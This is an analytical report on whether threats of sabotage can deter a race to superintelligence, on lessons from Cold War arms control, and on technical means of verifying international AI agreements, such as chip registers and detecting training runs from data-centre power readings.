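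Hendrycks and Khoja think states can see enough of their rivals' AI projects for deterrence to work. Frontier data centres are huge and give off a lot of heat, security at most labs is lax, and intelligence agencies would spy on them anyway. Jason Ross Arnold is less optimistic in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, writing in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), doubts that outside signals alone can show whether computing power is being used for civilian or military work. If they can't, deterrence would depend heavily on spies, who might succeed as long as lab security stays lax.

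Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a state could demand inspections by threatening sabotage. Abecassis considers this circular, because the threat isn't credible until the state can see what it is threatening to punish, and it needs inspections to see that. The state could threaten something else the rival values, but that would be closer to blackmail and more likely to start a wider conflict.

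Analysts also disagree about how much time a state would have to respond. Abecassis says a recursion might move too fast for anyone to react, while Hendrycks and Khoja say it would take months or years in most projections. Abecassis would rather draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Such a line is easier to monitor, but neither government is likely to accept it without an agreement, because it would also hold back ordinary uses of AI. Trump backs a rapid expansion of data centres, so a Chinese threat to attack them for being too large would probably look like aggression.

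### Could sabotage stop a project?

Abecassis doubts that threats of sabotage can stop a rival from gaining a decisive lead. Developers track a model's performance closely during training and can go back to a saved copy if something goes wrong. The Stuxnet computer worm, which attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI hardware is spread over many sites and operators, so a similar attack would probably run into defences before it had done most of its damage. In tabletop exercises Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept going at a slower pace. He admits this is a limited sample.

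Physical attacks have similar limits. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr says that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja point to weaknesses that would take less force to exploit, such as fragile supply chains for AI hardware. They also note that protecting a project against every kind of attack would take time and money that its developers could otherwise spend on getting ahead.

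Even if sabotage would work, the threat of it may not deter a state from trying to gain a decisive lead. In an earlier critique, Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller argued that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged. If so, it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state determined to race would still have to spend heavily on protection, and that attacks triggered by especially risky methods could push it towards safer ones. If it pressed on regardless, its rivals would at least know what it intended. These are real benefits, but they would not stop the project.

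However, a rival that is only a few months behind may not need to stop the project. If China is six months behind and delays the leading American lab by six months, the lead is gone. Stealing the finished model would have a similar effect. But a delay that hits both countries equally leaves the gap unchanged. People worried about loss of control might still welcome the extra time, although researchers under constant attack, in a country that fears war, would struggle to use it for safety.

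### Would anyone take the risk?

A state that threatens sabotage can be threatened in return. Wildeford and Delaney note that America's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. Chinese leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American domination later to the risk of nuclear war now. Most people also see training an AI model as normal business, whereas firing missiles at a data centre would be extraordinary. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. In their view, trying to dominate the world through artificial superintelligence is the aggressive act and sabotaging the attempt is self-defence, though the American government would presumably disagree.

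Katzke and Futerman argue that the option of a small attack may make things worse, because a state that expects a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike to stay contained might be more willing to attack than if its only choice were all-out war. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared that each side would watch the other with near paranoia, producing a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja largely accept the danger but attribute it to the race. They think a state like Russia, with a weak AI industry, might go to war if it lost hope of either sabotaging its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

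In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built ASI. If so, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and if they did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. He multiplies these to get about 25%, which he treats as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. But on his own definitions, the first two steps already produce the delay, so the chance of a six-month delay should be 42%, and 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down. These figures are one researcher's guesses, but they highlight the possibility that China attacks and the United States retaliates, which is the outcome deterrence is meant to prevent.

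Attacking a rival now for fear that it will be too strong later is called preventive war. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out what might push a state into such a war over AGI, whether to secure AGI's advantages for itself or to deny them to a rival. Much depends on what leaders believe. The newsletter Import AI, discussing a later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, says the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI.

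Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss artificial superintelligence (ASI) as science fiction while it remains theoretical, and find it hard to imagine the United States or China fighting a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. They are less confident about what would happen if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. States have fought preventive wars before, and the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962.

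This complicates efforts to warn governments about ASI. Two rival governments won't agree to limit ASI unless they believe it is dangerous. But if they become convinced that it would be decisive, they also have more reason to attack each other's projects. A warning that stresses loss of control seems safer than one that stresses military dominance, because it gives both governments a reason to stop building ASI rather than fight over it.

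### Would nuclear weapons still protect the loser?

In his chapter of the Perry World House collection, James Fearon argues that a country could come second in AI and still be safe from conquest. If so, it would have much less reason to start a preventive war. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, which is why North Korea can deter an American invasion despite its tiny economy. AI might make the United States far richer and its army far better, but in Fearon's view this would not let it conquer a country that could still destroy American cities.

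To change this, AI would have to enable either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation under real conditions, so even a superintelligence would struggle to estimate the chance of success reliably. A country could also isolate its command systems more thoroughly from outside networks to protect them against hacking, and use decoys to make its weapons harder to find.

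Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb delivered by other means. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

Fearon's argument is persuasive against the idea that ASI would quickly and reliably disarm China or Russia, but less persuasive against capabilities that nobody can yet describe. He sets aside mind control, for instance, and says that no sensible discussion of policy is possible if one allows AI any ability consistent with physics. Rendall and colleagues cite the opposite view, that people guessing whether ASI could disarm a nuclear power are like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon also takes no position on whether AI might escape human control, so a state that accepts his whole argument could still want to sabotage a reckless project.

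Fearon's account of nuclear crises also bears on MAIM. He compares wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and crises between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A weaker side may therefore win if it cares more. If China expected American ASI to end its independence, it might care more about stopping an American project than the United States cared about finishing it, so its threat would be more credible than its military strength suggests. But if Chinese leaders agreed with Fearon that their nuclear weapons would still protect them, they would have less reason to accept so much risk.

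Mazarr doubts that there will be one decisive moment. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many steps and at different times in different fields, with years between a discovery and its practical use. He also cites reports that Chinese experts see no approaching moment of profound strategic disadvantage. Mazarr wrote early in 2026, before Amodei warned that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. Faster research would bring the steps closer together, but Fearon points out that a new weapon design still needs factories to produce it and then an army that knows how to use it.

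### Why Taiwan raises the stakes

Taiwan is a likely place for a conflict over AI to begin, because China claims the island and Taiwanese factories supply much of the hardware for American AI. Katzke and Futerman include chip factories among the possible targets of a preventive attack. A blockade or war that stopped production in Taiwan could hold back American AI for years without an attack on American soil. But it would have little immediate effect on chips already in data centres, so it would hinder a project several years from completion more than one a few months away.

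American chip controls reduce what China would lose if Taiwan's chip factories stopped, because they limit how much of the factories' output China can buy. The loss would still be serious, since Chinese companies rely on Nvidia chips made in Taiwan.

AI could also change the military balance around Taiwan. Fearon thinks the first state to use advanced AI to find and hit targets might be able to seize territory that matters less to a rival than its own survival. His example is China using it to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Those forces could protect themselves by moving and spreading out, but changing how they operate takes time, so China might be tempted to act before they had finished.

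A war between the United States and China over Taiwan could easily spread to AI, even if it started for other reasons. Delaney notes that attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish once the two countries were fighting. By then, neither side would have much reason to begin with the mildest form of sabotage, so they might not follow the careful steps that Hendrycks and colleagues propose.

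### Do such threats help or hinder agreements?

Hendrycks and Khoja think that wary rivals won't accept a halt unless they can detect violations and stop them. In the earlier example, American leaders accepted a 10% risk of losing control of ASI rather than a 20% risk that China would build it. If they believed they could find and stop three out of four Chinese projects, the 20% risk would fall to 5%. Holding back would then be safer than building, as long as the attacks added less than five percentage points of equally disastrous risk, such as nuclear war. If they expected to stop only one in four, the risk would still be 15%, and they would build.

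Threats of sabotage can make AI projects harder to find and stop. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States hardens its data centres, hides its progress and promises massive retaliation for any attack. Mazarr also recommends dispersing and protecting AI infrastructure, but with a formal promise not to attack China's projects. He argues that MAIM gets the Cold War backwards, because peace then depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to discourage attacks by making the AI industry better able to survive them.

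Resilience reduces the temptation to attack, but it also makes a halt harder to enforce. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if states harden their projects against subtler sabotage, rivals may have only military strikes left. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and should not want the strongest cybersecurity. But a lab that Chinese spies can enter may also be open to criminals and terrorists.

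Threats probably do more good once there is an agreement to enforce. Brundage distinguishes a pre-emptive strike, which may happen partly because the two sides have no common standards, from a threat to punish a clear violation of standards both have accepted. With agreed standards, the rival knows what will provoke a response and how to avoid it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, called for a similar arrangement in 2023, a moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre.

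But an agreement would not make it much safer to bomb a data centre in China or the United States. Brundage would start with measures like tariffs, embargoes, or cutting off chips and cloud computing, and keep military action for extreme cases. The United States can do more of this than China because it controls much of the chip supply. China's best equivalent is restricting its rare earth exports, which would hurt American industry as a whole but would not quickly shut down a data centre already running.

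## When have hostile powers limited dangerous technology together?

The United States and the Soviet Union prepared for war with each other for forty years while signing a string of arms control agreements. But *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that states have mostly armed without agreed limits, even when limits would have left both sides better off.

Rivals can sign an arms control treaty without becoming friends. The historian John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three motives: to have fewer weapons, to get rid of weapons that reward striking first, and to restrict the other side more than oneself. One treaty can serve all three, so a hawk and a pacifist may both support it.

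### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its government seriously considered giving them up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes a series of proposals for international control, starting with one that the physicist Niels Bohr put to Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944. The most detailed American proposal came in March 1946 from a committee led by Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The committee proposed that a United Nations agency own all the world's uranium and run every activity that could lead to a bomb. The agency would spread its plants across several countries so that none would have a big head start if the scheme collapsed.

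President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch toughened it by threatening violators with "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" and removing the Security Council veto on atomic matters. His version also began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States would hand over its bombs only at the end. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace objected that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that the plan required it to give up both at once. The United States could then have withdrawn, having given up almost nothing.

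The Soviet counterproposal put disarmament first. Andrei Gromyko proposed that countries destroy all their atomic weapons within three months of the treaty taking effect, and that each country punish violators under its own laws. The United States would have given up its weapons with little way of knowing whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

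Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that a fairer sequence would have saved the plan. Stalin had committed to building a bomb after Hiroshima and did not want foreign inspectors, who could have found targets for an American attack. Many American officials thought the bomb gave them leverage over Moscow. They also expected to keep their monopoly for years (one war plan assumed it would last until 1956), so they saw little reason to trade it away.

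*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the failure of the Baruch Plan that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Eighty years after the plan, Global Times made much the same complaint about Dario Amodei's proposal for an AI slowdown.

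### Two deals that limited no weapons

Before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, both superpowers had proposed better communication between their leaders, but the Soviet Union had made it part of a package for general disarmament. In December, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hot Line Agreements*, the United States suggested agreeing on such measures one at a time. The two countries signed the hotline agreement six months later.

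The hotline required little of either side. Each government maintained the equipment on its own territory, and operators tested the line every day, so both sides would soon notice a fault. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* explains that the line carried text because leaders talking by telephone would have relied on hurried translation. During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the two sides used it almost two dozen times, including to explain what American warships were doing in the Mediterranean. Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward", which seems accurate.

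Hotlines only help if both sides answer them. North Korea ignored South Korea's calls for nearly two years from February 2016. The United States and China have had a line between their leaders since 1998, but after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 dealt with collisions between American and Soviet warships and mock attacks on ships by aircraft. It banned mock attacks, shining lights at the bridges of the other side's ships, and getting in the way of its formations. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the agreement did not affect the size or weaponry of either navy.

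Each navy gave up a way of intimidating the other. The Soviets appear to have feared that their own inexperienced officers might start a superpower confrontation, according to McKinney (2019), a review of David Winkler's history of the agreement. They also wanted fixed minimum distances between ships and aircraft, which the Americans opposed. The Soviets gave way after the Americans promised that the two sides could revisit the issue, according to an article for the U.S. Naval Institute.

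Smith writes in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* that American and Soviet naval staffs settled the treaty's text in two nine-day sessions and kept it away from political attention. Checking compliance was easy because the crew of a harassed ship saw the violation. The two navies sent complaints through naval attachés and met every year to review them. In 1985 the American navy secretary said incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

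The agreement had gaps. In 1988 Soviet ships rammed two American warships off Crimea, in waters it did not cover, and Russian jets have since flown dangerously close to American ships. Still, the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018) records that the two navies held their annual review in July 2018, four years after Russia seized Crimea.

The AI incident channel that Washington and Beijing took up in 2026 is similar in that it requires neither side to give up any capability. But unlike a navy, which knows where its ships are, a government might learn of an AI incident late because the company responsible had not reported it.

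### Keeping the bomb from everyone else

In the 1960s the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes how this prospect drew the United States and the Soviet Union into a tacit partnership. Neither wanted more countries to be able to start a nuclear war, and the Soviets particularly feared a West German bomb.

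Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to get them. In return, they could get help with civilian nuclear power, and the countries with nuclear weapons promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The superpowers gave up little that they wanted. They could no longer help allies get the bomb, and the United States had dropped a plan for a nuclear fleet shared with its European allies. But both superpowers kept their own arsenals and went on enlarging them.

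Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency checked that countries were not diverting nuclear material from civilian plants to weapons. They mostly looked at what governments had declared, so Iraq could run a secret weapons programme until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then gained stronger inspection powers. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

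Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Four of the eight on McNamara's list built them, and one of those, South Africa, later dismantled its bombs. The treaty is only part of the reason so few countries have them. Germany, Japan and Australia had American protection, and Washington put heavy pressure on allies such as Taiwan and South Korea when they showed an interest in the bomb. The treaty gave the superpowers a rule to cite when they applied that pressure.

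### Capping the rivals themselves

The United States and the Soviet Union began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969 and signed two agreements in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty let each country defend only two areas against missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each. An interim agreement, usually called SALT I, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. It left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States with 1,054.

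The Soviet Union wanted to stop an American missile defence that might have worked better than its own, and it wanted the United States to treat it as an equal. The United States wanted to halt a rapid Soviet build-up of missiles. The Americans had stopped adding launchers in 1967, so the freeze required little change from them. Nixon also traded away a missile defence that Congress might have cancelled anyway, since it had survived a Senate vote in 1969 by the narrowest possible margin.

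By giving up large missile defences, each side made it less likely that the other would feel it had to strike first. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and a surprise attack could destroy 900 of the other side's. The remaining 100 are plenty to deter the attack. But if the attacker also has a defence that can stop 95 of them, only five get through, and a reckless leader might take the risk.

Neither side let inspectors in, so each relied on satellites, which could count missile silos and spot large radars. Both governments promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide things from them. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied for years that this was a violation, then admitted it in 1989. The treaty otherwise largely held until the United States withdrew in 2002, when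 Russia was far weaker than the Soviet Union had been.

SALT I was less effective because satellites could show how many launchers there were but not how many warheads each missile carried. The agreement did not limit warheads per missile, and the Americans were already fitting three to some of theirs. A force of 1,000 missiles could therefore grow from 1,000 warheads to 3,000 without breaking the agreement. The Soviets did the same a few years later, and both arsenals kept growing. Kissinger, who had negotiated the deal, later said he wished he had thought harder about what multiple warheads would lead to.

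### A ban without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention, also signed in 1972, went further by banning a whole class of weapons, but it provided for no inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the United States each had a veto.

Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969. His advisers thought the weapons had little military use for a country with nuclear arms, and they worried that cheap biological weapons would mostly help weaker states. Washington could accept a ban that was impossible to verify because it did not expect a country that cheated to gain a decisive advantage.

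The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, hiding much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

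Ken Alibek, who helped run Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon had ended the American programme. The lack of inspections let the Soviet Union cheat, but it also kept the United States from proving its own compliance.

### What the lasting deals had in common

| Agreement | Would the weaker side have been safe? | Was there a recent scare? | Could a rival see cheating? | Did it last? |
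|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | No | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Not without inspectors | Never agreed |
| Hotline, 1963 | Yes, it limited no arms | Cuban missile crisis | Yes | Yes |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Often, through alliances | China's first test, 1964 | Partly | Mostly |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Yes, it limited no arms | Collisions at sea | Yes | Mostly |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Yes | None in particular | Yes, by satellite | Until 2002 |
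| SALT I, 1972 | Yes | None in particular | Yes, for launchers | Its five-year term |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Yes | None in particular | No | The Soviet Union broke it |

The clearest difference between 1946 and 1972 is that by 1972 the Soviet Union could destroy the United States regardless of exactly how many missiles each side had, so it could safely stop building more. Zaidi and Dafoe include rough equality of power among the very different circumstances that might have saved the Baruch Plan. Boudreaux and colleagues think the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

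A state can accept weaker forces than its rivals if it still feels secure. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted six battleships for every ten of America's or Britain's, and limits on fortified bases in the Pacific made it hard for anyone to attack Japan's home waters. These terms satisfied Japan until its leaders wanted an empire in Asia. Japan cheated on the limits and abandoned them in the 1930s.

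Scares matter less to arms control than people often suppose. The Cuban crisis clearly hastened the hotline between Washington and Moscow, but the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy failed even after Hiroshima had shown how destructive the new weapon was. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger doubts that Cold War false alarms did much to make governments more open to arms control. A scare probably helps most with measures that demand little of either side and that officials have already drafted.

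Hostile powers are more likely to limit weapons that they can see. Coe and Vaynman find that most Cold War agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor without the other's help. They find the same pattern between the world wars, when the most successful limits covered large warships, which spies could count. Limits that require inspectors are harder to agree on because inspections might reveal too much else about a country's defences.

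The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is an exception to this pattern. It let American and Soviet inspectors into each other's bases and even stationed them outside missile factories. The Soviet Union also gave up more missiles, destroying 1,846 to America's 846. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power wanting to end an expensive rivalry. Vaynman argues in a later book, summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, that uncertainty from domestic political change can make arms control possible. This is encouraging, but diplomats can't bring about a change of leader in a rival state.

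Third parties were also weak enough for the superpowers to ignore. SALT I did not count British, French or Chinese missiles, though the Soviets complained about the British and French ones. China's arsenal is much harder to ignore today. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. American officials had long wanted the next agreement to include China.

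Finally, leaders had to win support for a deal at home. Nixon had made his name as an anti-communist, so few people could accuse him of being soft on Moscow, and the Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2. Jimmy Carter signed a second SALT treaty in 1979 but asked the Senate to put it aside after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Truman had chosen Baruch to win over Congress, which helped the plan in Washington but made it harder for Moscow to accept.

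### The sceptics' case

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) dismisses the idea that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals. It also argues that Washington tolerates cheating to protect the negotiating process. Both claims have some support. American officials publicly raised suspicions about Sverdlovsk in 1980, yet the United States stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2014 they accused Russia of breaking the 1987 missile treaty, but the United States did not leave it until 2019. But Washington also pressed Moscow about the Krasnoyarsk radar for years and eventually got it dismantled.

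The first complaint is more worrying for AI. In most of the deals that lasted, each side gave up something it did not want very badly, such as the freedom to harass ships or a missile defence of doubtful value. The 1987 treaty is the best counterexample, but the Soviet leader who signed it no longer saw the rivalry as his predecessors had. By this standard, a deal to stop AI from helping terrorists make pathogens looks achievable, while a halt to frontier development would have almost no precedent.

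The smaller deals have also outlived the larger ones. In *Mitigating Miscalculation*, Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) observe that the United States and Russia have no arms control between them for the first time since 1972, but judge that modest agreements to give notice of missile launches have been durable and successful. This may only mean that governments keep promises that require little sacrifice. Such agreements are still useful if the main danger is a misunderstanding.

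### Where the comparison with AI fails

Nixon could order the navy to stop harassing Soviet ships, but a president who promised to slow frontier AI would need new laws or the cooperation of the several rival private companies that build it. Some of those companies' researchers could also move abroad.

Restraint on AI would also cost far more than arms control, which usually saved money because missiles earn nothing. An AI model can earn billions and has many civilian uses. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) therefore recommends practical rules for each sector and warns that the nuclear comparison raises false expectations. Sector rules are sensible for medical or financial AI, but they would not cover what two governments should do about a system that could escape everyone's control.

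AI also changes much faster. SALT took two and a half years to negotiate and froze launchers for five. If better algorithms doubled what a chip could do every year, the same chips could do 32 times as much by the end of a five-year freeze. Chips would then be like SALT's launchers, easy to count but a poor measure of the danger. A lasting agreement would need regular revision, and each revision would give both sides a chance to leave.

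Software can also be copied. Inspectors under the 1987 treaty could watch workers cut up or crush a missile and know that it was gone. A company that deletes a model in front of an inspector may still have another copy. A country that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, so keeping dangerous AI from third parties may require preventing even a single release. Governments enforcing the NPT had more time, because a country that obtained a bomb design still had to make the plutonium or enriched uranium.

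Uncertainty about the danger may be the largest obstacle. In 1946 officials had photographs of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in ruins. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the accident risks from AI are subtler, depend more on theory, and may cause no visible disaster before governments need to act. In the Perry World House collection, Sarah Kreps argues that this long period of ambiguity is itself dangerous because it makes governments more likely to miscalculate. Scott points out in *Beyond the Space Race* that the AI race also has no clear finish line, so rivals could disagree about whether anyone had crossed it.

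AI also has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful. Once a country has enough nuclear weapons to destroy its enemy after suffering an attack, further warheads add little, and this let the superpowers accept limits. If Zaidi and Dafoe are right that AI has no such point, the country in second place might never feel secure enough to stop. But James Fearon argues that nuclear weapons would protect the loser of an AI race from conquest. If so, China already has much of the security that the Soviet Union lacked in 1946.

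Some differences make AI easier to govern than nuclear weapons. Unlike a bomb, an AI that nobody controls might act against the country that built it, so two governments that believed in this danger would have a selfish reason for restraint that Truman and Stalin did not have. The supply chain for AI hardware is also narrower. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each of the dual-use goods on the main nuclear export control list, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. This helps governments control who gets new chips, but it is less useful for monitoring how people use the chips they already have. Unlike uranium, chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect.

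## Can rivals check each other and share safety work without exposing secrets?

A government that limits its own AI will want to know that its rival is doing the same. It could ask to send inspectors, but inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see enough to help plan an attack. Coe and Vaynman think this trade-off between transparency and security is the main reason arms control is rare. After the 1991 Gulf War, for example, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. In their account, it did so because it feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was protecting hidden weapons. The inspections therefore never convinced the world that Iraq's weapons programmes had ended, which contributed to the war of 2003.

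### How good does the checking have to be?

Coe and Vaynman model a state, B, that is tempted to arm in secret, and another, A, that wants to prevent this. A rewards B for complying and withdraws the reward if it catches B cheating or if B's new weapons appear. Leaving aside how heavily states discount the future, B complies if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that A detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded, and k is what the effort costs. G is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than if the deal simply collapsed. S is the value the deal saves by avoiding an arms race or war, and it limits how large the reward can be.

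If λ = 0.1, k = 1, S = 10 and G = 50, B complies as long as τ is at least one third, so B will comply even if A misses most cheating. If the weapons are worth twice as much to B (G = 100), τ has to be at least 89%. A government that expects superintelligence to be decisive will therefore want much better checks than one that expects AI to bring a moderate advantage.

If A's spies and satellites can't achieve the necessary τ, B has to let inspectors in. But what the inspectors learn may make attacking B more attractive, and if they learn enough, A would do better to break the deal and attack. No deal works if A needs more checking than B can safely allow.

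### Why AI is awkward to inspect

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies this trade-off to AI, using two ideas from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely the economy and the armed forces use it. Missile silos are easy to recognize and stand apart from ordinary industry. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or germ weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. If a technology is hard to distinguish, inspectors have to look closely, and if it is also highly integrated, they learn a lot that has nothing to do with the agreement.

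AI does badly on both counts because its chips are so versatile. A cap on all large training runs avoids part of the problem, because inspectors only have to distinguish those runs from other work, regardless of who the work is for. But they would still learn a lot. Daley points out that records of chip use could show how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. A rival could also keep the records and analyse them years later with better AI.

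### Finding and counting the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two jobs: checking that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules, and checking that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres.

Intelligence agencies can already use satellites and spies to look for a rival's hidden data centres without its permission. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think this shows roughly what a rival is doing but doesn't reliably show what its data centres compute. A state could avoid detection by using ordinary-looking buildings or spreading the work over many sites. Evidence from spying is also awkward to use, because a government that publishes it may lose the source, and other countries may be unable to check it.

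A chip register would record where each advanced chip is and who owns it. Governments could start one with ordinary record-keeping. Belfield suggests giving every chip a unique identifier, then auditing a random sample, which could reveal chips that disappear between the factory and the data centre. The register would also show each government where the other's computing power is, and that information could be used to choose targets. New chips are fairly easy to cover because few factories make them, but the register would miss chips that have already been smuggled. Harack and colleagues note that the most powerful gaming chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. A register that left them out would therefore have a large gap.

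Inspectors could then visit data centres to compare the chips with the register and look for tampering. Belfield also describes a check between visits, in which an auditor sends puzzles to random chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing else about its work. The visits reveal more. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) warn that inspectors could learn about a site's security systems and the weaknesses of its hardware. Keeping AI data centres away from military sites would limit the damage. A cheating state might move secret work before an inspection, so inspectors would need the right to arrive at short notice. Counting chips takes no new technology, but it doesn't show what the chips are computing.

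### Finding out what the chips are doing

Some of Nvidia's recent chips already offer confidential computing, which can prove to an outsider what program ran on private data without revealing the data. In principle, it reveals less than any other method. But China would have to trust American chips and the United States would have to trust Chinese ones, and nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, considers confidential computing good enough for most commercial models but would not rely on current versions to withstand a determined American or Chinese attack. New security features would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's chips.

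Devices beside the chips are easier to trust, because both sides can help design and build them on older production lines. A network tap records the data that chips exchange, and Harack and colleagues think such devices might take as little as several months of focused work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for one. A badly secured tap could leak an entire model. A cheat might also run a cable around the tap, so inspectors would have to check the wiring and keep watching it. Even with a perfect recording, researchers need a way to show from the traffic that a cluster ran only the work its owner declared, which Baker and colleagues list as an open problem.

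Power meters reveal less. During training, thousands of chips alternate about once a second between computing, which uses a lot of power, and exchanging results, which uses less. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents software that tracks this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, the software caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false alarm rate.

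They then simulated eight ways to hide. Only one worked: varying the amount of work in each step enormously. This hid training in up to 73% of five-minute readings, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87% of the runs. In small experiments, training an equally good model this way also took 93% to 267% more computing power. The result is encouraging, but the power data came from a model of a data centre, not a real one. The detection method also detects a rhythm rather than training itself, so other work with a similar rhythm triggers it.

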